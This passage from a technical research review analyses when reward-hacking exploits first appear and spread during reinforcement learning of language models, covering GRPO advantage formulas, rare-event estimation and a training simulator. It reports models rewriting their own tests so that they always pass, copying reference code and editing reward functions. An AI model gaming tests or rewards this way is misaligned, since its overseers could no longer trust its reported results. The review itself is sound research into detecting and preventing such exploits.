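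The team also trained agents with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Those agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, so this undirected exploration was not a substitute for these stages.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested deliberate stepping stones with language models. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), who review 19 experiments in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, report that the models were trained in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions in an environment that had not been part of training, though in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Retraining the models not to game the earlier environments did not eliminate this behaviour or the effect of the curriculum, and harmlessness training did not eliminate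 the behaviour either.

Uuk and colleagues rate this as weak evidence about real-world risk, because developers may never train a model on such a curriculum by accident and the resulting rates were low. The low rates matter less for when exploits first appear. Even at 0.1 per cent, a training run with 256 rollouts per step would sample the behaviour after about four steps. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen an exploit that had never been rewarded before.

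Ordinary training may also make an exploit likelier before it is ever rewarded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, by 32 to 170 per cent in four pairs of open models. If the delay is proportional to 1/p₀, increases of this size in an exploit's initial rate, p₀, would shorten it by 24 to 63 per cent. But these models already gamed specifications often enough to measure, and the rate of a one-in-a-million exploit may not rise by the same proportion. Some of the reasoning training may also have rewarded hacks directly.

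### What this does to a forecast from the initial rate

A forecast that uses only the starting model's rate assumes that the rate stays constant until the first hit. Suppose instead that other learning makes the exploit's rate grow by a factor of eᵏ per step from its initial value p₀. With N rollouts per step, the expected number of hits reaches one at step

t = ln(1 + k/(Np₀)) / k

For 256 rollouts per step, this gives:

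| Initial rate | Constant rate | Doubles every 100 steps | Every 50 steps | Every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39 | 35 | 31 | 25 |
| 0.001% | 390 | 190 | 130 | 77 |
| 0.0001% | 3,900 | 480 | 290 | 140 |

Growth in an exploit's probability before it is rewarded can make the policy first sample it thousands of steps sooner if it starts at one in a million, but makes little difference if it starts at one in 10,000. If the probability doubles every 20 steps, an exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer takes only about six times as long to appear, instead of a hundred times as long.

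The LeetCode screening runs suggest roughly how fast an exploit's rate might grow when hacks are not rewarded. A rise from 0.09 to 0.9 per cent over 200 steps means the rate doubled about every 60 steps. This is more an illustration than an estimate, because the starting figure is very uncertain and the screening may have caused some of the growth. No published experiment seems to have tracked an exploit's rate in reinforcement learning from well before its first appearance. Doing so would require measuring probabilities too small to estimate by sampling.

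The rate can also fall before the first hit, for example when entropy collapses. A forecast based on the initial rate can therefore be wrong in either direction. The table shows only the case in which other learning helps the exploit.

The starting model's rate of producing an exploit predicts well when the exploit will first appear in training if that rate is at least one in ten thousand rollouts, because the policy will probably sample the exploit before much else has changed. The prediction is less reliable for rarer exploits, especially those made of steps that the task itself teaches. Counting near-exploits, such as correct answers that include their own test function, at several checkpoints would show that an exploit is becoming likelier earlier than counting complete exploits in the starting model would.

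## Why a sampled exploit may spread late or never

Qwen3-4B probably wrote its first successful test overwrite within about five steps of LeetCode training, but hacks took 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct answers. Such gaps are the main objection to the idea that exploration determines when exploits appear. A sampled exploit spreads only if it scores higher than the model's other attempts at the same problem. So when an exploit spreads may depend more on how much reward honest solutions earn than on when the policy first samples it.

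### What a success is worth

Suppose that k of the G rollouts in a group pass and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is k/G. Each pass lies 1 − k/G above the average and each failure lies k/G below it, so the variance is

(k/G)(1 − k/G)² + (1 − k/G)(k/G)² = (k/G)(1 − k/G)

Dividing each distance by the square root of the variance gives the advantages:

A(pass) = √((G − k)/k)  and  A(fail) = −√(k/(G − k))

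*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same pair of formulas. For a group of 16 they give:

| Passes in the group | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.7 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures |

A successful exploit counts as a pass. Its advantage is 3.9 if no other rollout passes, 1 if seven honest solutions also pass, and 0 if every other rollout passes. Exploits therefore gain most on problems the model can't solve honestly.

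Averaged over groups with different numbers of honest passes, a successful exploit's advantage is about 1.9 if honest attempts pass 20 per cent of the time, 0.97 if they pass half the time, and 0.28 if they pass 90 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, each success reinforces the exploit about a fourteenth as strongly as it would on a problem that honest attempts never solve. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports the same shrinkage in ordinary training, where most advantages move towards zero as accuracy rises. An exploit that spreads slowly at first can therefore lose most of its advantage as honest attempts improve.

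The average success rate on a training set can hide this. If the model solves every problem half the time, a successful exploit gets 0.97 on average. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, the average success rate is the same, but a successful exploit gets 3.9 on the unsolved problems and 0 on the solved ones, for an average of 1.9. Because a working exploit isn't penalised on the solved problems, a habit learned on the unsolved ones can spread to them.

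GRPO favors unsolved problems partly because it divides by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that this division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Without the division, a lone pass in a group of 16 would get an advantage of 0.94, while each pass in a group with eight passes would get 0.5. The lone pass would then get 1.9 times as much, instead of 3.9 times, so the preference for unsolved problems would be weaker but would remain.

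### Easier and harder training problems

Wong and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affected their LeetCode exploit. They built three training sets of 992 problems each, which Qwen3-4B initially solved in 20, 38 and 49 per cent of attempts. Without a monitor, the model ended up hacking in every run on the hardest set and in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest. Hacking also took hold about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed hacking rates, so honest success seems to have prevented the exploit from ever taking hold in some runs.

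With ten runs per set, a difference between ten hacking runs and six would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the later onset is stronger evidence. Some of the 70-step delay arises because onset is defined as the point when hacks outnumber correct answers, which requires more hacks when correct answers are common. This probably accounts for only a few steps, because the hack rate is usually rising fast by then.

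The exploit may also have started out rarer on the easy problems. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, so an initial rate a little over half as high would add 70 steps to a delay of 80 to 100. Such a difference is plausible because difficulty also affects how often models try to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made three games harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and the hack rate of finished models rose with difficulty in most cases. Harder problems can therefore make an exploit spread sooner in two ways, by making the policy sample it more often and by raising its advantage when it does. Wong and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

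Developers have run into the same pattern by accident. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast code for graphics processors. In early runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, many answers simply called the reference program they were supposed to replace. *Kevin* explains that hacked programs were probably the only ones earning a reward, so dividing by the standard deviation reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. It still cheated in subtler ways, such as optimising only the simple operations and leaving the computationally demanding ones alone, so they had to add stricter checks. The new model's greater ability to solve the task honestly may not be the only reason the switch helped, since it also started with different habits.

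Researchers who want a model to hack give it hard problems. Golechha and colleagues switched to a harder collection and filtered it until Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of the problems, which made hacking more consistent. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) goes further. Its 103 programming problems have incorrect tests, so honest solutions cannot compete with hacks, and its prompts hint at the hacks. The standard run lasts only 24 steps.

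### When the environment adds two rewards together

When the only reward is pass/fail, an exploit cannot raise the reward on a problem that the model always solves. It can if the environment adds a second reward, because an answer with a perfect task score can still earn more total reward.

Prime Intellect ran this comparison with its planted word "silver". The company kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same and changed only how it calculated the visible score from a list of checks, such as writing exactly five sentences. The word's initial rate should therefore have been the same in all five settings.

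| How the visible score was calculated | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model couldn't solve the visible task, almost as fast when it had already solved it, and most slowly when it could still improve. Prime Intellect calls this "competing gradients". Each training step carries a limited amount of information, and the less of it is about the visible reward, the more can be about the hidden one.

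The standard deviation offers a more specific mechanism, if the trainer divides by it as GRPO does. Let w be the weight of the hidden reward and σ the spread of visible scores within a group of G. If using the word doesn't affect the visible score, a lone text containing it gets an average advantage of about

w(1 − 1/G) / √((1 − w)²σ² + w²(1/G)(1 − 1/G))

When every text has the same visible score, σ is zero and w cancels out, so for a group of 16 the advantage is 3.9, however small the hidden reward. The advantage is the same whether the shared score is 0 or 1, which would explain why an impossible task and a finished one both help the exploit. With w at 0.3 and σ at 0.2, the advantage falls to about 1.8. In a trainer that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the visible score would have to slow the word's spread in some other way, for instance through the parameters that both behaviours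 share.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The two settings with room for improvement were the slowest, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. They also differ from each other by 19 steps, which is more than the gap between the faster of the two and the slower solved task. The amount of improvement doesn't explain their order either, since the visible score rose further in the run where the word spread sooner.

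This also makes it less surprising that the rule against words containing the letter "v" helped "silver" to spread. If the visible score averages ten checks and w is 0.3, breaking one rule lowers the score by 0.07 points, while "silver" adds 0.3. The actual loss may be even smaller, because common words such as "have", "every" and "over" also break the rule, and a text that already contains one loses nothing more by adding "silver". To discourage an exploit, a rule that conflicts with it therefore needs a penalty larger than the exploit's reward, and honest answers need to be able to satisfy the rule.

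### Exploits that are hard to carry out

An exploit can also spread slowly because it often fails. Under a pass/fail reward, an exploit becomes more common only on problems where it succeeds more often than honest attempts do. For example, an exploit that works two times in three will become rarer on a problem the model solves honestly three times in four. Failed exploits are penalized especially heavily on easy problems. If the other 15 rollouts in a group all pass, a successful exploit gets an advantage of zero and a failed one gets −3.9.

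Difficult problems don't always favour the exploit. After training on Countdown puzzles, the models that Khalifa and colleagues tested hacked less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set. This is consistent with harder problems making the hack harder to execute. Writing code that returns the expected answers to visible tests requires some understanding of the task, whereas a test function that always returns True works equally well on any problem.

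Wang and colleagues link how fast an exploit spreads to how hard it is for the model to produce. In almost every CHERRL run where the model hacked the reward, the planted feature's frequency rose by at least 40 per cent in the 100 steps after onset. The exception involved a fixed layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce on request only 66 per cent of the time.

They then varied the size of the bonus for this layout and for certain words in health answers. The table shows the steps at which each feature reached a given share of the top-scoring answers.

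| Bonus | Words, 20% | Words, 60% | Layout, 20% | Layout, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 168 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 111 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 100 | 169 | 312 |

A larger bonus made the words common sooner. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 brought them to the 20 per cent mark 46 steps earlier, but doubling it to 1.0 gained only another 13 steps. The returns should diminish if the trainer divides by a standard deviation that grows with the bonus. Part of the gain may come from how it was measured, because a larger bonus lifts more answers with the words into the top-scoring group.

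The layout took about 140 steps to climb from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the bonus. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of producing the layout limited its spread, and that the size of the bonus mattered little. However, a success rate of 66 per cent should slow growth by only about a third, and the words rose four times as far in 18 to 29 steps. More than tripling the bonus also changed when the layout reached 20 per cent by no more than two steps. If the bonus were driving the layout's growth, a larger one should have sped up even a difficult feature a little. Perhaps the layout was spreading for some other reason, such as the ordinary judge scoring structured answers higher. Tracking its frequency in a run without the bonus would settle this.

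An exploit also spreads slowly if the model doesn't carry it over from one problem to the next. EleutherAI suspects this is why its Qwen 3 models were so slow to learn hacking.

### Hacking that falls and comes back

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe runs in which the models tried to hack from the first step, so discovery can hardly have been the obstacle. They trained Microsoft's four-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite run_tests(), and the rewards and number of rollouts per step matched those used by Wong and colleagues.

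During the first ten steps or so, a large share of rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solutions didn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models tried honest solutions, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that couldn't fail, and hacking became dominant. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9 per cent of its answers to test problems and Llama in 78.9 per cent.

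The early decline in test rewriting makes sense under GRPO. A model that writes its own test can easily get an expected value wrong, and then even a correct solution fails. Rewriting the tests in this way probably scored worse than leaving them alone.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to the scarcity of honest reward. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner in both models when the cap was lower.

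The cap experiment is the more informative of the two because it doesn't change the starting model, the problems or the sampling settings, so the policy's initial chance of producing the exploit stays the same. The direction of the result is expected, since the cap restrains honest solutions but not hacks, but it does show that competition between them can by itself change when hacking begins.

Discovery may still have played a part. The print-statement version is a different exploit from the version with real checks, and it may have been rare at first. If so, it may have risen late because rare exploits usually take longer to spread, and the delay happened to overlap with the failure of a more obvious exploit. Wu and Tang suggest instead that the models learned from their honest attempts what a passing answer looks like. Counting the print-statement rewrites alone, from the first step onwards,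 would help distinguish these explanations. If the count rose steadily on a logarithmic axis through the honest phase, that would point to ordinary growth.

A collapse can also have causes other than competition. In several of their long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward fall to near zero after the model had learned to hack. With further training, the model learned to hack again, more robustly. The most striking case was the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on a set of programming problems called APPS. The researchers have no explanation for the collapse and say it may simply be a malfunction of the training process.

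Honest solutions can't have displaced the hacks in these runs, because they would have earned the same reward. The environment also gave a smaller reward for putting the reasoning in the right tags, so a total near zero implies that the model was failing to do even that, which looks more like a general breakdown of its output than a change of strategy. In runs like these, an exploit can cross the threshold used to measure onset more than once.

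### Telling discovery from competition

The sum of waits for a rare exploit puts both explanations into one formula:

delay ≈ (1/(Np₀)) × (1 + g)/g

Exploration determines the first factor, through the number of rollouts per step, N, and the exploit's initial rate, p₀. Competition affects g, the proportional rise in the exploit's rate after each hit. With 256 rollouts per step, an initial rate of 0.1 per cent and a g of 5 per cent, the delay is about 82 steps. If honest success halves g, the delay rises to about 160 steps, almost the same as if the initial rate had been halved. If honest success reduces g to zero, the exploit never spreads, however often the policy samples it.

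Discovery matters more for very rare exploits. At an initial rate of one in a million, the average wait for the first hit is about 3,900 steps, which far exceeds the 70 steps that easier problems added in LeetCode or the twofold range in Prime Intellect's sweep. Once the policy samples an exploit every few steps, the value of each hit matters more.

A developer could tell whether an exploit was sampled late or only spread late by saving every rollout and later searching them for the exploit, starting from the first training step. For each rollout that contains the exploit, the developer should record whether it passed, what advantage it received and how many other rollouts in its group passed.

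| What the record shows before takeoff | Likely cause of the delay |
|---|---|
| No hits, then takeoff soon after the first few | Discovery |
| Many hits that passed, with advantages near zero | Honest success on the same problems |
| Many hits that failed | An exploit that is hard to carry out |
| A slowly growing number of hits with large advantages | Growth from a low initial rate |

Such a record would also help explain why the models in Countdown-Code that had a final hacking rate near zero after reinforcement learning alone didn't learn to hack. The final rate can't distinguish models that never edited the checker from models that edited it on puzzles they were already learning to solve.

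Two further runs could confirm the diagnosis. Quadrupling the number of problems per step makes the first hit come sooner without changing how much the exploit grows per step, so it should speed up onset most if slow discovery is the main cause of the delay. Replacing some of the problems with easier ones should delay onset if competition matters. The developer would first have to measure the exploit's initial rate on both sets of problems, because a model may try to cheat less often on easier problems, which could also delay onset.

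## Predicting when an exploit will take over

Developers can use a record of every rollout to explain a delay after a run. Before the run, they have only samples from the starting model and evidence from earlier runs to predict whether an exploit will take over and roughly when.

### What clean samples can rule out

If an exploit does not appear in n samples, the upper limit on its rate p is about 3/n. This comes from setting the chance of no hits, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent and solving for p. Keeping the expected number of hits below one in a run of 51,200 rollouts requires a rate below 1 in 51,200, and showing that the rate is that low takes about 154,000 samples without a hit. A run of any length needs about three such samples for every planned rollout. Even then, a policy expected to produce one hit per run has a 63 per cent chance of sampling the exploit at least once.

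The bound holds only for the model that produced the samples. If learning other things doubles the exploit's rate every 50 steps, an exploit whose rate starts at the bound will appear about five times in the run instead of once. The developer can sample again at later checkpoints, but each new bound takes as much sampling as the first.

A few hits don't help much either. An estimate of p₀ based on ten hits has a standard error of about 32 per cent, and a forecast of the delay has a similar relative error because the delay is roughly proportional to 1/p₀. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a reliable estimate for an event that occurs once in 100,000 samples takes around a million samples.

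### Extrapolating from the likeliest prompts

The average rate also hides differences between prompts, and an exploit may start on the few prompts where it is most likely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast behaviours that a small test set is unlikely to reveal. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of the model's answers to it that show the behaviour. From the prompts they test, they forecast the largest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

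Each elicitation probability p is first converted to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Along this line, if p is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The line then predicts that p will be about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 queries and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

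Jones and colleagues mainly tested whether versions of Anthropic's Claude would give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts of the single highest probability were that close. These forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

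In reinforcement learning, the queries would be training problems. A developer with 100,000 problems could sample many attempts at each of 1,000 of them, then forecast the highest probability of an exploit on any of the rest. The forecast would assume that the remaining problems come from the same source as the sampled ones, and it would be fitted to ten data points. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude.

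Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact text. This takes a single pass through the network but misses every rewording, and an exploit such as a fake test function can be written in many ways. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The method doesn't account for training, because it forecasts the behaviour of a fixed model as the number of queries grows.

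### Making the exploit common and correcting for it

Importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events, can need far fewer samples. The developer draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, in which the exploit is common. Each exploit then counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to produce that answer:

estimated rate = average of E(x) × p(x)/q(x)

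E(x) is 1 if answer x contains the exploit and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal.

Suppose the original model begins its reasoning with a certain sentence once in a million rollouts, and uses the exploit in half of those. The proposal begins with the same sentence one time in ten and then continues as the original would. A hundred draws from the proposal will contain about five exploits, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or one in 100,000. The estimated exploit rate is therefore 5/100 × 1/100,000, or one in two million, which matches the original model's true rate.

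But if the original model also reaches the exploit by another route once in 10,000 rollouts, and the proposal almost never samples that route, the estimate will usually stay near one in two million. That is about 200 times too low, and the samples will not show the error.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. They calculate the vector from examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs. They see the method as a remedy for Jones and colleagues' reliance on a single-text proxy.

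Their estimates also suggest that a rate measured with one wording may be a poor guide to the rate with another. They had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the paraphrases more effective. Paraphrasing one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from under one in a million to 19 per cent. The lower figure is hard to verify, but a change of several orders of magnitude would greatly alter the forecast for an exploit. A developer who edits the training prompt after measuring the initial rate should therefore measure it again.

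### Borrowed reasoning

EleutherAI applied importance sampling to coding exploits during training, in a method it calls reasoning interpolation. The group first fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B, the donor, on problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning. The donor still reasoned when asked to solve a problem, and its reasoning often led to an exploit. The group then put the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning and let that model continue.

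For a set T of problems, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/|T|) × Σₜ (1/mₜ) × Σᵢ E(xᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where mₜ is the number of attempts at problem t, yᵢ is the borrowed opening, xᵢ is the completed answer, and p and q are the opening's probabilities under the studied model and the donor. The method depends on openings that lead to exploits and that the studied model might plausibly have written itself.

The donor did better on that measure than the alternatives. Its five-word openings led to an exploit 4.1 per cent of the time and had an average log probability of −15.8 under the studied model, or roughly one in seven million. Openings that Claude wrote on request led to an exploit only 0.5 per cent of the time and had an average log probability of −28.8. Openings from a donor in the Qwen family led to an exploit nearly as often as the related donor's, but the studied model was far less likely to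 produce them, with an average log probability of −44.5.

The group also measured the true rates by plain sampling, which makes it possible to check the estimates:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
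| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, partly because most early exploits followed innocent reasoning, which openings about cheating can't represent. The estimates improved only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then one exceeded 100 per cent. A developer could not have used the estimates to certify a run as safe.

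EleutherAI had more success with the trend. For each exploit type, it fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit's rate would ever pass 10 per cent. It measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit type that emerged is scored higher than one that didn't. With the later cutoff, the AUC was 1.00, so the slopes perfectly separated the types that emerged from those that didn't. The AUC was 0.52 with Claude's openings, about the same as guessing, and 0.82 with the unrelated donor's.

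The group is cautious about this result. The training was supervised fine-tuning on exploits, so the model never had to find an exploit and get rewarded for it. The comparison was also easy, because eight of the ten cases in which no exploit emerged came from models trained on unrelated data. The test therefore mostly measured whether the slopes could distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. Only two of the ten cases came from the exploit-trained model, and random scores would rank both below the six cases in which that model did develop an exploit about one time in 28.

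The table gives another reason for doubt, because the overall estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose by half. In a less favourable comparison, a slope through two or three points could easily have the wrong sign. Beigi and colleagues developed a score that rises while visible hacking is still low. It is another candidate for an early signal, and it comes from actual reinforcement learning.

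### Better estimates of very rare events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why proposals so often fail. They show that the variance of an importance-sampling estimate from N samples is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where μ is the true rate and r is the share of the proposal's samples that contain the event. The term χ² measures how far the proposal departs from the original model in its mix of ways to reach the event. Training a proposal to produce an exploit raises r, but it can also make the proposal favour one version of the exploit over those the original model would actually use. This raises χ², and samples from the proposal are unlikely to show it.

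The method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common and penalises the resulting proposal model for straying from the original. It needs a surrogate, a quantity that can guide the training before the event ever appears, but no examples of the event itself. For the LeetCode exploit, the surrogate might be the probability of starting to define run_tests(), since every version of that exploit includes the definition.

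Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the simplest family, which were defined by the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95 per cent of estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. If half of a proposal's samples contained the event and χ² were zero, the standard error would be only about 9 per cent, so the proposals probably still sampled the routes to the event in the wrong proportions.

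The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues samples from the original model instead of a proposal distribution. It periodically sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in promising groups, and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate remains correct on average. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a version guided only by the toxicity score was less efficient than plain sampling.

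This method's main attraction is that its samples remain useful if the definition of the event changes. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling, two proposal-based methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, while the best weighted ensembles stayed within about 2 per cent. Developers often discover new variants of an exploit after they start looking, so this robustness could matter as much as efficiency.

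*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". The published tests mostly involve short texts, harmful answers or small models. It is harder to estimate the rate of a coding exploit that emerges after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and even an accurate initial rate would not be enough to predict how fast the exploit becomes more common.

### Simulating the training run

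Deng and colleagues try to predict the growth as well. Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the network and tracks only how often the policy produces each of three behaviours on each training problem: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. It learns how these frequencies change from a few earlier runs and then simulates a run with different settings. The simulation has five stages:

1. Sample the starting model to estimate the three probabilities for every problem. In the main environment this took 1,024 answers per problem.
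2. Select the problems that the training schedule would use next, and draw a set of imaginary rollouts for each from a multinomial distribution, the equivalent of rolling a weighted three-sided die. With probabilities of 20, 1 and 79 per cent, 16 rollouts might give three correct answers, one hack and 12 others.
3. Give each imaginary rollout an advantage, as GRPO would. Here the correct answers and the hack would each get 1.73, assuming all the others earned the same lower reward.
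4. Use these advantages to update the probabilities on every problem, including problems that weren't in the batch.
5. Repeat until the planned end of training, then start again from the beginning. The main test used 100 simulated runs for each set of training settings.

The fourth stage contains everything the simulator learns. For each problem, SimHack stores how far training has moved the logits for correct answers and for hacks from their starting values. Leaving out a smoothing term, it updates this shift Δ by the rule

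new Δ = Δ + η × (A·Δ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. The multiplicative term A strengthens or weakens a shift that has already happened. The additive term b creates a new one, so a hack on one problem can start hacking on another where the policy has never hacked.

Both terms depend on the batch. SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other problems and one for how others affect it. It combines these lists to calculate the effect of any problem on any other. Deng and colleagues fit the numbers so that the predicted shares of the three behaviours match those in the earlier runs.

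The simulator uses the logarithm of the starting model's hack rate, which is undefined for a problem on which the model never hacked in 1,024 attempts. Deng and colleagues therefore substitute a small positive probability. The attempts show only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, so the simulated starting rate on such a problem is partly an assumption.

### How well the simulator predicted onset

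To build and test SimHack, Deng and colleagues carried out 325 training runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took roughly 9,000 A100 GPU-hours. All but 20 runs used the run_tests() loophole, and the others used prompts that asked for minimal code.

In the run_tests() environment, the hacks counted towards the 50 per cent onset threshold include failed attempts and correct solutions accompanied by a test function that would approve a placeholder answer, reject the reference solution or check less than the real tests. Onset here therefore measures how common the behaviour is, including instances that earn no extra reward.

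For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same settings, and used it to predict the larger model's runs under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate, and each had ten real runs. For comparison, they also used five of the real runs to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

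| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can predict a recipe's onset better than running the recipe itself because onset varies a great deal between repeated runs. When the problems with the highest initial hack rates came last, the medians of two sets of five runs differed by 45 per cent on average. Simulating 100 runs removes most of this noise from the forecast, but the five runs used for scoring are still noisy. By a rough calculation, a forecaster who knew each recipe's true median would have missed by 12 to 17 per cent on this test. SimHack's error of 11.3 per cent is therefore about as low as the test could show, and with eight recipes it probably includes some luck.

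One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, was also easy to forecast, and both forecasts had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking didn't take over in these runs, and Deng and colleagues assign the final training step to any run that never reaches the threshold. Without this recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

The second row of the table may matter most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over. The 20th percentile is the step by which only a fifth of runs have reached onset, and the loss penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack's forecasts of this percentile were hardly better than those from five real runs.

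SimHack's ten small reference runs took about 133 processor-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 hours each. Not counted in that total is the initial sampling of 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. This required about a million samples from the larger model, as many as 20 training runs of 200 steps would generate. Generating samples takes less compute than training on them, and the developer can reuse them for every recipe that starts from the same model, so SimHack saves compute mainly when the developer compares many recipes.

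### Changing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose between orders of the same training problems. They designed orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and tested them in real runs. Onset came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, so the model trained for almost twice as long before hacks made up half its output. The share of honest correct answers before onset was also 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

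This is a large effect for a change that requires no extra resources, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed. The researchers had already designed the curricula to delay hacking, and they report no real runs of the designs that looked worse in simulation. The rank correlation between simulated and real onset across the eight curricula was 0.79. If hacking started later in all four chosen curricula than in all four standard ones, both in simulation and in real runs, the expected correlation would be about 0.76 even if the order within each group were random.

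The definition of onset may also exaggerate the effect of problem order. The hack rate at each step is measured on the problems in the current batch, so a schedule that saves hack-prone problems for later can keep the measured rate low without changing how the policy would behave on them. Measuring every policy on the same fixed set of problems would show whether the schedule delays hacking or only changes which problems are in the batch.

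The same issue affects the finding that moving from easy to hard problems can make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks. This agrees with the effect of difficulty in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs. But a batch of hard problems might also contain more hacks even if the policy hasn't changed, which would also make the measured onset earlier.

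In some runs, using more rollouts per problem also led to earlier onset. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model being more likely to discover the exploit. If the initial rate was near the 0.09 per cent that Wong and colleagues reported for the same model and loophole, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem would make the exploit first appear only about three steps earlier. Faster growth after discovery, which the two-behaviour model also predicts for larger groups, probably explains more of the difference.

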